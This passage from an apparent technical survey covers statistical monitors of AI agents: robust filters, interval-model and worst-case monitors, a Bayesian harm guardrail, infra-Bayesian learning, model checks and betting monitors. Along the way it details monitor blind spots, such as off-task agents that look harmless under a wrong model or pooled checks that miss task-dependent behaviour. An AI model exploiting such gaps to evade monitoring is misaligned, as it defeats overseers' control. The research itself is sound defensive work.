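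Shen and colleagues proved that for linear Gaussian models, starting from the same prediction, this filter never moves its mean further than the Kalman filter does. For a state that is a single number, they also proved that its variance is at least as large as the Kalman filter's. They compared it with other filters in 500 simulations of two-dimensional tracking, each with 1,000 steps. WoLF was the most accurate when only the readings were wrong. The new filter did better when the object's motion had heavier-tailed noise than the model assumed, especially when the object made unexpected manoeuvres. The new filter has no robustness setting to tune, but it ran 10 to 20 times slower than the Kalman filter.

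The original version approximates nonlinear dynamics by a straight line through the current estimate. Kean, Shen and Oates (2026), in *An Unscented PrO Kalman Filter*, instead pass a fixed set of points, spread across the belief, through the dynamics. They tested this on the 60-variable weather model with hidden switches, using 100 random seeds for each of three conditions. In the first two, all the predictively oriented filters clearly beat their ordinary counterparts. With strongly nonlinear dynamics, the best new version was more accurate than the straight-line version with every seed. The straight-line version's squared error was 3.3 times as large, and its average penalty for assigning low probability to the true state was 27 times as large.

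The filter's squared error was 3.9 times that of the best version when the points had the usual default spacing, although its probabilities scored better. Using the points in the correction step as well took seven times as long and gave a larger squared error on nine of ten seeds. Kean and colleagues note that all their experiments use a single weather model and assume little noise in the dynamics. Nobody has yet shown that the filter is stable over long runs.

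### A monitor with a few hypotheses

A monitor that chooses between "on task" and "off task" has a different blind spot from the Kalman filter. An action changes its belief only through the ratio of the two likelihoods, so an action with a probability of one in a million under one hypothesis and two in a million under the other counts as much as one with probabilities of 30% and 60%. The first action suggests that both hypotheses are wrong, but the correction step discards that information when it divides by the total probability.

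The weighting idea carries over to monitors that observe labels, since giving each action its own exponent does not require a Gaussian. However, a label such as "unusual" has no natural distance from its prediction, so the designer has to base the weight on something else, such as the probability the monitor assigned to that label before seeing it. Score matching in this form does not carry over because it requires derivatives with respect to the observation, which do not exist for labels. A filter with a few states can calculate its predictions exactly, so it does not need ensembles or the fixed sets of points.

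The β-divergence and a rule from the worst-case approach both work directly on labels. The rule limits how much any one observation can count, as the best worst-case test between two hypotheses does when a small share of the observations under each could come from any distribution. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier examples, including the monitor that treats touching stored passwords as strong evidence that the agent is off task.

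| Update | Honest agent, half its actions unusual (nats per action towards off task) | Honest agent repairing a login system (nats per action towards off task) | Password actions needed for 99 to 1, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | +0.067 | +0.03 | 1 |
| β-divergence, β = 0.5 | +0.044 | −0.12 | 56 |
| Limit of 1 nat per action | +0.067 | −0.15 | 5 |

Both methods clear the agent that is repairing the login system, because it was falsely accused on the basis of a few actions with enormous likelihood ratios. They do not clear the agent whose actions are unusual half the time, because that error comes from many ordinary actions, none of them an outlier. The last column shows a drawback of the β-divergence, which makes the monitor give almost no weight to touching passwords even when it really is a sign of an attack.

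The monitor applies forgetting by multiplying its log-odds by a factor $\lambda$ before each new action. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and an honest agent whose actions are unusual half the time, the log-odds settle around 1.3 nats, or odds of 3.8 to 1 for "off task". Chance still pushes the belief above 99% about 5% of the time. But the monitor detects changes faster. If the agent goes off task after a long on-task run, the belief typically returns to even odds after about 13 actions, compared with 96 for a fixed-goal monitor that has seen 100 on-task actions. Forgetting also discounts the prior, so the belief drifts towards even odds when the evidence is uninformative. If off-task agents are rare, the monitor needs to add back a little of the prior log-odds at every step.

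Predictively oriented filtering also has an exact form for two hypotheses. Minimising the two penalties gives

$$\log\frac{b_t(\text{off})}{b_t(\text{on})}=\log\frac{\bar b_t(\text{off})}{\bar b_t(\text{on})}+\frac{\ell_{\text{off}}(o_t)-\ell_{\text{on}}(o_t)}{b_t(\text{off})\,\ell_{\text{off}}(o_t)+b_t(\text{on})\,\ell_{\text{on}}(o_t)}.$$

The new belief appears on both sides of the equation, so the monitor has to solve for it numerically. Starting from even odds, an unusual action raises the belief in "off task" to 65%, compared with 67% under Bayes' rule. For the honest agent with a 50% rate, the average push is zero when the belief is two-thirds. The belief does not settle there because each update uses only one action. By a rough calculation, it exceeds 99% about 5% of the time, whereas the ordinary monitor's belief eventually stays above 99%.

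The two-thirds is a mixing weight that gives good forecasts of the agent's labels. It does not mean that two-thirds of such agents are off task, and in this example none are. After a reading of 10, the Gaussian filter can widen its belief towards 10, but a monitor with two hypotheses has no third possibility to assign belief to. If an action is equally improbable under both hypotheses, the monitor's belief does not change.

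A more serious problem arises when off-task agents are rare. If the monitor is nearly certain that the agent is on task, the denominator is close to $\ell_{\text{on}}(o_t)$, and each action changes the log-odds by about $\ell_{\text{off}}(o_t)/\ell_{\text{on}}(o_t)-1$. For an on-task agent that fits the model, this change averages exactly zero, so the log-odds wander at random, whereas Bayes' rule would move them towards the truth by an average of 0.18 nats per action. Suppose the monitor assumes a fixed goal and starts with a one in 10,000 probability that the agent is off task. Under Bayes' rule, at most about one on-task run in 10,000 would ever reach even odds. Under the predictively oriented update, a rough calculation suggests that about one in 20 would do so within 100 actions, even though the model is correct.

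## Can a monitor reason over a set of models instead of one?

Discounting and robust filters limit the damage from a wrong model, but they still start from a single model. A monitor can instead keep a set of models that its designer considers possible, compute the risk under each one, and report the highest. If the set contains the correct model, the reported figure is an upper bound on the risk rather than a best estimate. Distributionally robust filters use the same idea to estimate a position, while the methods below use it to bound the probability of harm.

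### Ideal and cautious monitors

Skurka and colleagues apply this to hidden Markov models. They define risk as the probability that the system breaks a safety rule within a fixed number of future steps. Their *ideal monitor*, $M^*$, knows the true model and reports the expected risk given the observations so far. It can still misjudge a particular run, because it doesn't see the hidden state, but no other monitor with the same observations has a lower mean squared error. A monitor $M$ is *cautious* if it never reports less risk than the ideal one:

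$$M(\tau)\ge M^*(\tau)\quad\text{for every sequence of observations }\tau.$$

A monitor that always reports 100% is cautious and useless, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one.

They use an *interval model*, which gives each starting and transition probability as a range. Write $\mathcal H$ for the set of all ordinary hidden Markov models whose probabilities lie within those ranges, and $R_H(\tau)$ for the expected risk under model $H$. The monitor reports

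$$M(\tau)=\max_{H\in\mathcal H}R_H(\tau).$$

The monitor is cautious when the true model is in $\mathcal H$, because the maximum risk over $\mathcal H$ is then at least the risk under the true model, which is what the ideal monitor reports. If the true model is outside $\mathcal H$, this proof fails and the reported risk can be too low.

Their small example has three states. The system starts in a state that always looks blue and can move from there to a safe state or an unsafe state, both of which look orange. The chance of moving to the unsafe state in one step is at most 30%. The monitor sees blue and then orange. Suppose the chance of moving to the unsafe state is 10–30%, the chance of moving to the safe one is 30–60%, and otherwise the system stays in the blue state. The risk is then the chance of moving to the unsafe state divided by the chance of moving to either orange state. It is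 highest when the unsafe probability is 30% and the safe one is 30%, which gives 0.30/(0.30 + 0.30), or 50%. It is lowest when they are 10% and 60%, which gives 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60), or 14%. A monitor that used the middle of each range would report 31%, which could be well below the ideal monitor's figure.

### Computing the worst case

The set contains infinitely many models, so the monitor can't check them one by one. Skurka and colleagues adapt a method from *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021), which studies systems that are partly random and partly undetermined. In that paper's example, an aircraft is landing while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's sensor makes random errors with known probabilities, but the driver's actions have no known probabilities. The paper's monitor therefore reports the highest risk over all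 the choices the driver could make.

A monitor can run the usual filter and keep every belief that some sequence of choices could produce, but Junges and colleagues showed that the number of beliefs can grow exponentially. The monitor needs to keep only the extreme points of the set, but a system with $2n+1$ states can have $2^n$ of them, or about a million for 41 states. Discarding improbable states to save memory is unsafe, because the resulting error in the estimated risk has no upper limit.

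Their alternative computes only the risk for the observed run. It makes a separate copy of the states for each step of the run and adds two endings, "harm" and "no harm", after the last step. Any path that contradicts the observations goes back to the start. In the blue-and-orange example, with the worst probabilities, each attempt ends in harm 30% of the time and in safety 30% of the time, and restarts 40% of the time because the second observation would have been blue. The chance of eventually ending in harm is 0.30/(1 − 0.40), or 50%, which equals the risk given the observations. Restarting therefore turns a conditional probability into an ordinary one. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find the choices that maximise this probability in polynomial time. The same method handles ranges of probabilities by treating the exact values as the undetermined choices.

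Junges and colleagues tested both approaches on 50 runs per system, allowing one second per observation. On a 20,232-state airport model, filtering finished none of the runs and the alternative finished all 50. On a 45,073-state model of a robot that has to recharge, filtering also finished all 50 and stored about two beliefs on average, because the undetermined choices hardly affected the belief. The alternative needs more memory as the run gets longer, which could matter for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

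### Learning the ranges

Skurka and colleagues learn the ranges from recorded runs in which the hidden states are visible. They assume that the designer already knows the list of states and which transitions are possible. Each range starts out almost as wide as possible, and the learner treats it as worth $n$ earlier observations. If the system visits a state $N$ times and makes a particular transition $k$ times, the range $[l,u]$ becomes

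$$\left[\frac{n\,l+k}{n+N},\;\frac{n\,u+k}{n+N}\right].$$

When new data conflict with the current range, the learner uses a smaller $n$, so that the data count for more.

Suppose the range starts at 1–99% and $n$ is 10. If the system makes the transition on 30 of 100 visits to the state, the range narrows to 27–36%. If it has visited only five times and never made the transition, the range is still 0.7–66%. A monitor that used observed frequencies would treat the transition as impossible after those five visits.

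The ranges converge to the true probabilities as the data grow, but with finite data a range may not contain the true probability. The ranges' width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. If the true probability in this example is 30%, a range computed from 100 visits contains it about 63% of the time, and a range computed from 1,000 visits contains it only about 24% of the time. With 1,000 visits the range usually misses by less than two percentage points, so the monitor may still be nearly cautious, but the proof no longer applies.

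The system also keeps visiting the same common states, so additional data tend to come from where they are least needed. To correct this, Skurka and colleagues compute the lowest and highest risk for each run in a test sample. If the average gap between the two is above a chosen threshold, they collect new data starting from states that the runs with wide gaps could have reached, and repeat the process until the average falls below the threshold.

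### False alarms and misses on the benchmarks

The benchmarks were simulated aircraft landings, pairs of robots trying not to collide, and a game of snakes and ladders. For most of them, Skurka and colleagues trained each monitor ten times and tested it on 500 runs. When the learner had the full list of states, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous runs than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. Any monitor that reports higher risks tends to miss fewer, so keeping false alarms low is the harder test. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate stayed modest and closely followed the ideal monitor's. In the simplest landing benchmark, with 1,170 states, the two monitors behaved almost identically.

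Ordinary hidden Markov models learned from observed frequencies were less safe. On a robot benchmark with 1,001 states, they underestimated the risk in almost half the test runs, usually slightly, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The underestimates were much larger on a benchmark that Skurka and colleagues designed with dangerous regions the system rarely visits.

They also hid some of the system's variables from the learner, so its list of states was too coarse and the convergence guarantee no longer applied. In the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor clearly underestimated the risk in some runs, but in fewer runs than the ordinary model did. This is probably the more realistic test for a monitor of AI agents, since no designer has a complete list of the states an agent can be in.

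The method also worked poorly on large models. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every monitor's reports were far from the ideal ones, and a run on the full version of a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The time needed for each risk estimate is less of a problem. On a robot benchmark with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

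### How caution can flag every agent

The main objection to worst-case reasoning is that some model in the set will make almost anything look dangerous. For example, suppose the designer of the monitor with two labels allows for unfamiliar tasks by assuming that on-task agents take unusual actions between 30% and 50% of the time. Off-task agents still do so 60% of the time, and the goal is fixed.

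The method of Junges and colleagues uses a separate copy of the model for each step, so the worst-case rate can change from one action to the next. For an unusual action, the worst case is that an on-task agent acts unusually 30% of the time, and the odds that the agent is off task double. For an ordinary action, the worst case is 50%, and the odds fall by only a fifth. If an on-task agent acts unusually at a routine rate of 30%, the monitor's log-odds that it is off task therefore rise by an average of about 0.05 nats per action. Starting from a probability of one in 1,000, the monitor reaches even odds after about 133 actions. The guarantee still holds, because the reported risk is at least as high as the ideal monitor's, but the monitor eventually flags every on-task agent.

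Narrowing the range helps, because if its upper end is below about 46%, the belief about the routine agent drifts towards "on task" instead. The designer could also require the rate to stay the same for the whole run, in which case the highest belief in "off task" falls by 0.10 nats per action for the routine agent. But for the honest agent whose actions are unusual half the time, the worst case is still the original model with its 30% rate. After 200 actions, the belief that this agent is "off task" ranges from nearly zero to 99.8%. The range correctly shows that the result depends on the model, but an alarm based on the highest belief will still sound.

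By then the run contains strong evidence against the 30% rate for this agent, but a monitor that gives every model in the set an equal veto ignores that evidence.

### Cautious but plausible theories

The guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this evidence to update a probability for each theory of how the world works, following Bayes' rule. Before the agent acts, the guardrail searches for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high chance of harm. It blocks the action if that chance exceeds a threshold.

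Their simpler result covers independent observations from a fixed distribution. Write $b(i)$ for the current belief in theory $i$, $h(i)$ for the probability of harm it predicts, and $*$ for the true theory. The guardrail chooses the theory $c$ with the largest product $b(c)\,h(c)$. If the true theory is on a countable list with a nonzero prior, and the theories all make different predictions, the true theory eventually has the highest belief of all and keeps it. From then on,

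$$b(*)\,h(c)\;\ge\;b(c)\,h(c)\;\ge\;b(*)\,h(*).$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher belief than the true one, and the right inequality holds because $c$ has the largest product. Dividing by $b(*)$ gives $h(c)\ge h(*)$, so the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The result doesn't give the number of observations this takes, and an operator can't tell from the data when the bound has started to hold.

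An agent's successive actions are not independent, so a monitor needs the result for sequential data. This one relies on the fact that a likelihood ratio in favour of a false theory averages at most 1 when the data come from the true theory. The quantity $1/b(*)$ is 1 plus the odds of every rival theory against the true one, so on average it never rises. Ville's inequality, which limits how often such a quantity can grow large, then gives

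$$\Pr\big(b_t(*)\ge\delta\,b_0(*)\text{ at every step }t\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The guardrail ranks the theories by belief and keeps each one whose belief is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined belief in it and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\,b_0(*)$, the true theory stays in this set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. While it is in the set, the highest harm prediction in the set is at least as large as the true theory's. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 2,000. If its prior is zero, its belief stays at zero and no positive $\alpha$ keeps it in the set.

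The plausibility cut-off solves the problem of the honest agent on an unfamiliar task. Suppose the monitor has two theories with equal priors. On-task agents take unusual actions 30% of the time under one theory and 50% under the other. Under both, off-task agents take them 60% of the time, and the starting probability that an agent is off task is one in 1,000. In the table, being off task is the harm, $\alpha$ is 1%, and each action is assumed to provide average evidence.

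| Agent | Worst case over both theories | Worst case over plausible theories |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 30% unusual | Never above 0.1% | Never above 0.1% |
| Honest, 50% unusual | Passes even odds after 103 actions | Peaks at about 3%, then falls |
| Off task, 60% unusual | Passes even odds after 36 actions | Passes even odds after about 116 actions |

For the honest agent with a 50% rate, the monitor drops the 30% theory after about 53 actions, before it can cause a serious alarm. The drawback is that the monitor responds more slowly to the off-task agent, which for a long time looks like an honest agent on an unfamiliar task.

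The guarantee allows this delay or worse. With these settings, it allows the true theory to drop out in up to 2% of runs. Only 0.1% of runs are off task, so the bound could fail in every one of them. An operator who cares mainly about rare off-task runs would need a far smaller $\alpha$, which would make the monitor more likely to flag honest agents.

Bengio and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their experiment. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. A reward above a fixed threshold counted as an explosion, which killed the agent and ended the episode. The guardrail initially gave all 1,024 possible strings equal probability, so 95% confidence would require $\alpha$ to be below about one in 20,000. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the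 agent rarely died but earned little. It rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was close to one, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged harm predictions across the strings, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. At large values of $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

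Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guardrail allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. Over 25 actions, that risk compounds to a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A monitor that judges actions one by one therefore needs a threshold based on the length of the run.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems because a theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. If two theories predict the same observations and differ only in the harm they predict, more data never changes their relative probabilities. The cut-off then removes the theory that wrongly predicts harm only if that theory was improbable from the start.

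### When none of the theories is true

With independent data, part of the result holds even if the true theory is not in the set. If one theory is closest to the truth, belief still concentrates on it, so the guardrail's figure is eventually at least as high as the harm that theory predicts. But that prediction is not guaranteed to be close to the real probability of harm. Suppose a monitor has only the original model, with rates of 30% on task and 60% off task, and an off-task agent takes unusual actions 40% of the time. "On task" is the closer hypothesis, so the monitor becomes certain that the agent is harmless.

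Bengio and colleagues suggest developing bounds that need only partial explanations, so that no theory has to describe everything. *Imprecise probability*, an older body of work, allows this. It represents a belief as a closed, convex set of probability distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a *credal set*. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. An event then has a lowest and a highest probability, and a cautious decision-maker chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. *Efficient Computation of Updated Lower Expectations for Imprecise Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Chains* (Krak, De Bock and Siebes, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing such bounds when a hidden state can change at any moment. In principle, a monitor could use it to compute the lowest and highest probability that an agent is off task when the switching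 rates are uncertain.

*Infra-Bayesianism* extends this approach to agents that learn and act over time. Diffractor and Vanessa presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* as an attempt to solve the problem of a prior that leaves out the truth. This problem is especially hard to avoid when the world contains agents at least as complex as the learner, because the learner cannot model them exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only some features of the world and leaves the rest undetermined. For example, a hypothesis could be that on-task agents take unusual actions between 30% and 50% of the time, without specifying how the rate depends on the task.

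Learning is awkward when decisions depend on the worst case. Suppose an operator has two models, A and B, and sees evidence that A considered 50% likely and B only 1% likely. The operator can let an agent continue or pause it, and the models value the results as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Continue | Pause | Value if the evidence had not appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
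| Model B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the operator updates each model by Bayes' rule and compares the worst cases, continuing scores 0.2 and pausing scores 0.1, so the agent continues. Model B determines this choice even though it gave the evidence a probability of only 0.01. The infra-Bayesian update instead multiplies each value by the probability that the model gave the evidence, then adds the value the model expected from the outcomes that did not happen, weighted by their probability. This reduces the influence of a model that predicted the evidence badly, without any cut-off. Continuing then scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 under A and 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.504 under B, while pausing scores 0.45 and 0.496. The worst cases are now 0.35 for continuing and 0.45 for pausing, so the operator pauses the agent. The operator would have made the same choice in advance for the case in which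 this evidence appeared.

### What infra-Bayesian learners can guarantee

Proofs exist for restricted learning problems. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses an option $x$. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns every option a credal set $h(x)$, and in each round an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from the set that the true hypothesis $h^*$ assigns. The learner's *regret* over $T$ rounds compares its total reward with what it could have guaranteed by knowing $h^*$ from the start:

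$$\text{regret}=T\,\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_P[\text{reward}]-\mathbb E[\text{total reward}].$$

Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on this regret for certain families of hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case that a learner can handle in polynomial time. In this case, the reward is linear and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner's regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so with a hundred times as many rounds, its average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

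Under these results, the list no longer needs an exact description of the world, but it still needs a partial description that is true. If the designer assumes a range of 30–50% and some honest agents have a rate of 55%, the guarantee does not cover them. The guarantee is also about the reward from a series of choices, so it does not show that a monitor's probabilities are accurate.

Partial descriptions might help with the coarse models that caused trouble for Skurka and colleagues. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Brittany Gelb, describes decision processes in which each transition has a credal set instead of a single distribution. A designer can merge many detailed states into one and use the credal set to cover the differences between them. The agent still has performance guarantees for the detailed process. The set has to be wide enough to cover whatever the merged states leave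 out, so this protection again brings extra caution.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learner and measured that drawback in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent chose between two options, one with a 30% chance of a reward of 1 and the other with a 70% chance. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case without assigning a probability to the world being risky.

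| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution prevented most of the catastrophes that a badly wrong prior otherwise caused, but it led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Each choice of the worse option in those worlds adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the agent's median regret equals that of 99 wrong choices.

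The comparison also favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the Bayesian agent starts with an extreme prior. The reported regrets imply that the risky option caused a catastrophe about 1% of the time, for an average loss of 10 per choice. A Bayesian agent would avoid that option if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%, since the expected loss would then exceed the extra 0.4 in reward. Even a prior of 10%, far below the true 99%, would have led it to avoid the risky option.

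Infra-Bayesian agents can also combine the two approaches by giving a worst-case hypothesis an ordinary probability instead of always planning for it. The agent would take the higher-reward option if the risky world had a weight of 1%, but not if it had a weight of 10%. But the designer has to choose that weight, which is the kind of prior that worst-case reasoning was meant to avoid.

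## How can a monitor detect that its model is wrong?

The guarantees of worst-case reasoning no longer hold when the monitor's set of models doesn't include the true one, so operators need a way to detect this. They can't detect it from the belief itself, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them fits the data.

A monitor can reach almost the same belief whether or not its model fits the agent's actions. Suppose the monitor with two labels starts at even odds. A run of 35 actions, 21 of them unusual, gives odds of about 830 to 1 that the agent is off task. A run of 100 actions, 50 of them unusual, gives about 790 to 1. The first run matches the off-task rate of 60% exactly, but the second matches neither hypothesis. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, writes that a posterior shows only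 which of the available values are "less bad" than the others. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that the calculation assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, which statisticians rarely believe. They conclude that checking and revising a model fall outside Bayesian updating.

A monitor can check its model using the probability that the model assigned to each new observation before it arrived. The correction step already computes this probability, because it is the total that the step divides by. If observations keep turning out less probable than they would typically be if the model were right, the model fits badly.

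### Checking prediction errors

Engineers call the gap between a reading and its prediction the *innovation*. The usual test statistic for a Kalman filter is the normalised innovation squared, $z^2=(y-m)^2/(P+R)$, which is the same squared surprise that the score-matching filter uses. If the model is right, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of 1, and its average over 50 readings lies between 0.65 and 1.43 about 95% of the time. A higher average suggests that the filter is biased or understates its uncertainty, and a lower one suggests that it overstates its uncertainty. The test doesn't need the true state, so a monitor can run it live.

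Robust filters can bias this test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) studies filters that discard a reading when its statistic exceeds a threshold. The remaining readings have a lower average statistic than expected, even if the model is perfect. By the paper's formula, the average should be 0.76 instead of 1 when a filter discards the most surprising 5% of single-number readings. An engineer who compares 0.76 with 1 will conclude that the filter is too cautious and reduce the assumed noise, which makes the filter reject even more valid readings. The monitor should therefore compute the statistic on every reading, including discarded ones, or, in this example, divide the average for the remaining readings by 0.76.

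A *posterior predictive check* works for any kind of data. The analyst simulates many logs from the fitted model, chooses a feature to compare, and counts how often the simulated logs are at least as extreme on that feature as the real one. In the run with 50 unusual actions out of 100, the monitor is nearly certain that the agent is off task, so most simulated logs have about 60 unusual actions. Only about 3% have 50 or fewer, which is a hint that the model is wrong.

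Whether comparing simulated logs with the real one reveals an error depends on which feature of the logs is compared. If an agent retries failed commands, the longest run of unusual actions may look abnormal even though the total number looks normal. If the monitor estimates the rate of unusual actions from the log itself, the simulated totals will match the real one whatever the agent does. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, note that someone has to guess in advance which kinds of error to look for. They also note that even with unlimited data, the resulting p-values are not evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the model is correct, so they are not valid.

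One check converts every random quantity in the model, including the parameters and the data, to a number between 0 and 1. If the model is correct, the numbers computed from a single posterior draw are independent and evenly spread, so standard tests for clusters or dependence can reveal errors in the model. Dependence on time, for instance, would suggest that the model leaves out a trend. The check can still point to the wrong part of the model. For example, if the real noise has much heavier tails than the model assumes, the estimated size of the noise also looks wrong.

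Passing any of these checks is only weak evidence that the model is right. Thomas and Corander train a classifier to separate real data from simulated data, and they warn that a large p-value may only mean that there is too little data or that the classifier is too weak.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. A monitor runs the test after every action, and each run is another chance for a false alarm. With normally distributed data, testing the growing sample 100 times raises the probability of at least one false alarm to about 37%. As the number of tests grows without limit, that probability approaches 100%.

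*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms in a system where one language model scores another's output. The usual practice is to rerun a z-test, a standard test for a change in the average, on a moving window whenever a new score arrives. At the 5% level, this raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. When there was a real change, 16 of 60 "detections" came before the change.

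According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, Bayesian tests are immune to this problem only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. Some statisticians regard them as immune in general.

### Betting against the model

A *betting monitor* can check its model after every action and still control its false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes it as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets everything at each step. Before each observation, the monitor sets a payoff $e(o)\ge 0$ for every possible outcome $o$. It then multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the outcome it observes.

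The bet must be fair, which means that the model predicts no profit from it. If the model allows a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions for the next observation, as interval models do, the condition is

$$\sum_o p(o)\,e(o)\le 1\quad\text{for every }p\in\mathcal U.$$

If the model is right, the monitor's expected wealth never rises above 1. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold is 20.

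Ville's inequality guarantees that this probability covers the whole run, however long it is. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Not betting is also fair, since its payoff is 1 whatever the outcome, so expected wealth still cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of runs ever reached 20, those runs alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, which is impossible. The argument does not depend on when or how often anyone checks the monitor's wealth.

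Likelihood ratios are one source of fair bets. If the model gives outcome $o$ probability $p(o)$ and the monitor bets on a rival distribution $q$, the payoff $q(o)/p(o)$ averages exactly 1 under $p$. Kurečka and colleagues also proved that, for the models they study, including interval models, any alarm rule can be matched by a betting monitor that has the same false-alarm guarantee and raises its alarm at least as early on every run. The theorem doesn't show which bets to make, though, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

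### A worked example with wind

In the main example, an agent walks along a line of cells and chooses left or right at each step. The model assumes that the agent reaches the intended neighbour with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise slips to the other one. But a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. Both figures are outside the model's range.

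Suppose the agent always chooses right. The monitor could set a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip. This bet is fair, because even at the highest success rate that the model allows, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the real wind, the logarithm of the monitor's wealth grows by an average of

$$0.95\log 1.1+0.05\log 0.4\approx 0.045$$

per step. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes $\log 20$, or about 3.0 nats, so the alarm comes after about 3.0/0.045, or 67 steps.

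The calculation uses the average logarithm because each payoff multiplies the monitor's wealth. A payoff of 1/0.85 for success and zero for a slip is also fair, and in the wind it has a higher expected payoff, about 1.12. But the first slip would reduce the monitor's wealth to zero, and it could never raise an alarm after that.

Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chooses left 90% of the time. An ideal monitor that already knows the wind raises an alarm after about 130 steps. Its best bets gain about 0.021 nats on a move to the left and 0.051 on a move to the right, for an average of 0.024, which implies 124 steps. The other monitors have to learn what to bet on:

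| What the bets depend on | Steps to alarm with the best fixed bets | Steps to alarm while learning |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Predicted probabilities and the agent's position | 175 | 350 |
| How well each outcome matched its prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | – | 2,100 |

The slowest design estimates the wind separately for every cell and direction, although the wind is the same everywhere. The design that uses positions pools this evidence. It runs 300 fixed betting strategies side by side with equal starting wealth and adds up the results, so the successful strategies come to make up most of the total. Kurečka and colleagues proved that in an exact version of this mixture, the loss from not knowing the best strategy grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

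The bets that depend on scores come from *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025). To measure how well a model predicts, the paper's monitor reports a range for the model's average prediction score that is valid at every step. The score records the probability the model gave to the outcome, but not which outcome it was. When the agent mostly moves left, it slips 41% of the time instead of the predicted 25%, and the score reveals the model's error.

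If the agent chooses left and right equally often, the errors cancel. The average success rate is (95% + 55%)/2, or 75%, which is the middle of the model's range. Outcomes that the model gives a 25% probability happen 25% of the time, so the monitor cannot detect the wind with these bets, no matter how long the run is.

A monitor of AI agents could have the same blind spot. Suppose on-task agents take unusual actions 50% of the time when debugging and 10% of the time on routine work, and half their actions are debugging. Their overall rate is then 30%, which is what the monitor with two labels assumes, so a check on pooled labels would not detect the error. The monitor's belief would still drift towards "off task" in every long debugging run. An ideal monitor whose bets depend on the kind of task would reject the 30% rate after about 29 actions.

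A betting monitor can also be useless if it bets on the wrong rival to its model, according to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026). Suppose the model predicts that 60% of actions will be unusual, the monitor bets on 80%, and the agent's true rate is 50%. The monitor then loses 0.20 nats of log-wealth per action on average, so its wealth shrinks towards zero even though the model is wrong.

### The evaluation on 925 cases

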